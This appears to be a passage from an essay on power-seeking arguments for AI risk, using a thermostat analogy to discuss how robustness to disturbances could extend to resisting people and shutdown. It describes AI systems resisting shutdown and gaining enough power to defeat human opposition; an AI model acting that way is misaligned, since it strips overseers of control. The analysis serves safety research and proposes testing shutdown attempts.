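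He also argues that no agent could carry out a plan to remove every obstacle to its goal. The obstacles include hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and burrowing rodents, and the remedies interfere with one another. For example, metal beams keep out termites but can rust. He thinks no computer could work through all the combinations.

This is a good argument against a perfect optimizer, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that real systems can't literally maximize expected utility. But an agent can remove the ten most likely obstacles without listing the rest. We can't infer how far an agent will get, or what damage it will do on the way, from the fact that the full task is endless.

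Having many goals does not remove the tendency to gather resources. According to Heylighen, organisms compete for food and defend themselves because natural selection eliminated those that did not. He expects AI systems to lack this drive because people select them for usefulness. But being useful often means finishing a task despite obstacles, so this selection may favour robustness against a growing range of disturbances.

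### When people are the disturbance

Widening the class of perturbations can raise the minimum energy and number of responses a system needs but cannot lower them, because a system that recovers from everything in the larger class also recovers from everything in the smaller one. The thermostat needed 1,500 watts for mild days and 3,000 for hard frosts.

People can raise the minimum much further than the weather can, because they notice what a system does and try something else. If they have 64 ways to interfere and each requires its own response, a system that always reaches the same outcome needs 64 responses. If they invent another way to interfere, it needs 65. If the class includes everything that all people together could do to stop the system, the minimum may be enough power to defeat them, which would be the catastrophic degree of power that Thorstad finds missing from the other arguments.

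The inference is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on how much robustness the premise assumes. Recovering from storms and broken parts is no evidence that a system could withstand organized opposition, and people will organize only if they object to what it is doing. The minimum a system needs to be robust also doesn't determine how much it will take. It may hold far more, for example because its target is to accumulate something, and robustness neither requires nor prevents this.

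Resistance to shutdown can arise without anyone aiming for it. If an engineer adds a battery so that the thermostat keeps working when a storm brings down the power line, the battery will also keep it working when an operator pulls the plug to stop it. The thermostat responds to both events in the same way because both reach it as a loss of current. Likewise, a robot that has learned to get around blocked doors will get around a door that someone has blocked on purpose, unless it can tell the two cases apart and treats them differently.

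The engineer can fix the thermostat by adding a switch that disconnects both the battery and the mains, which no storm does. For a system that learned its responses in training, someone would have to test whether any such switch exists, and include shutdown attempts among the perturbations.
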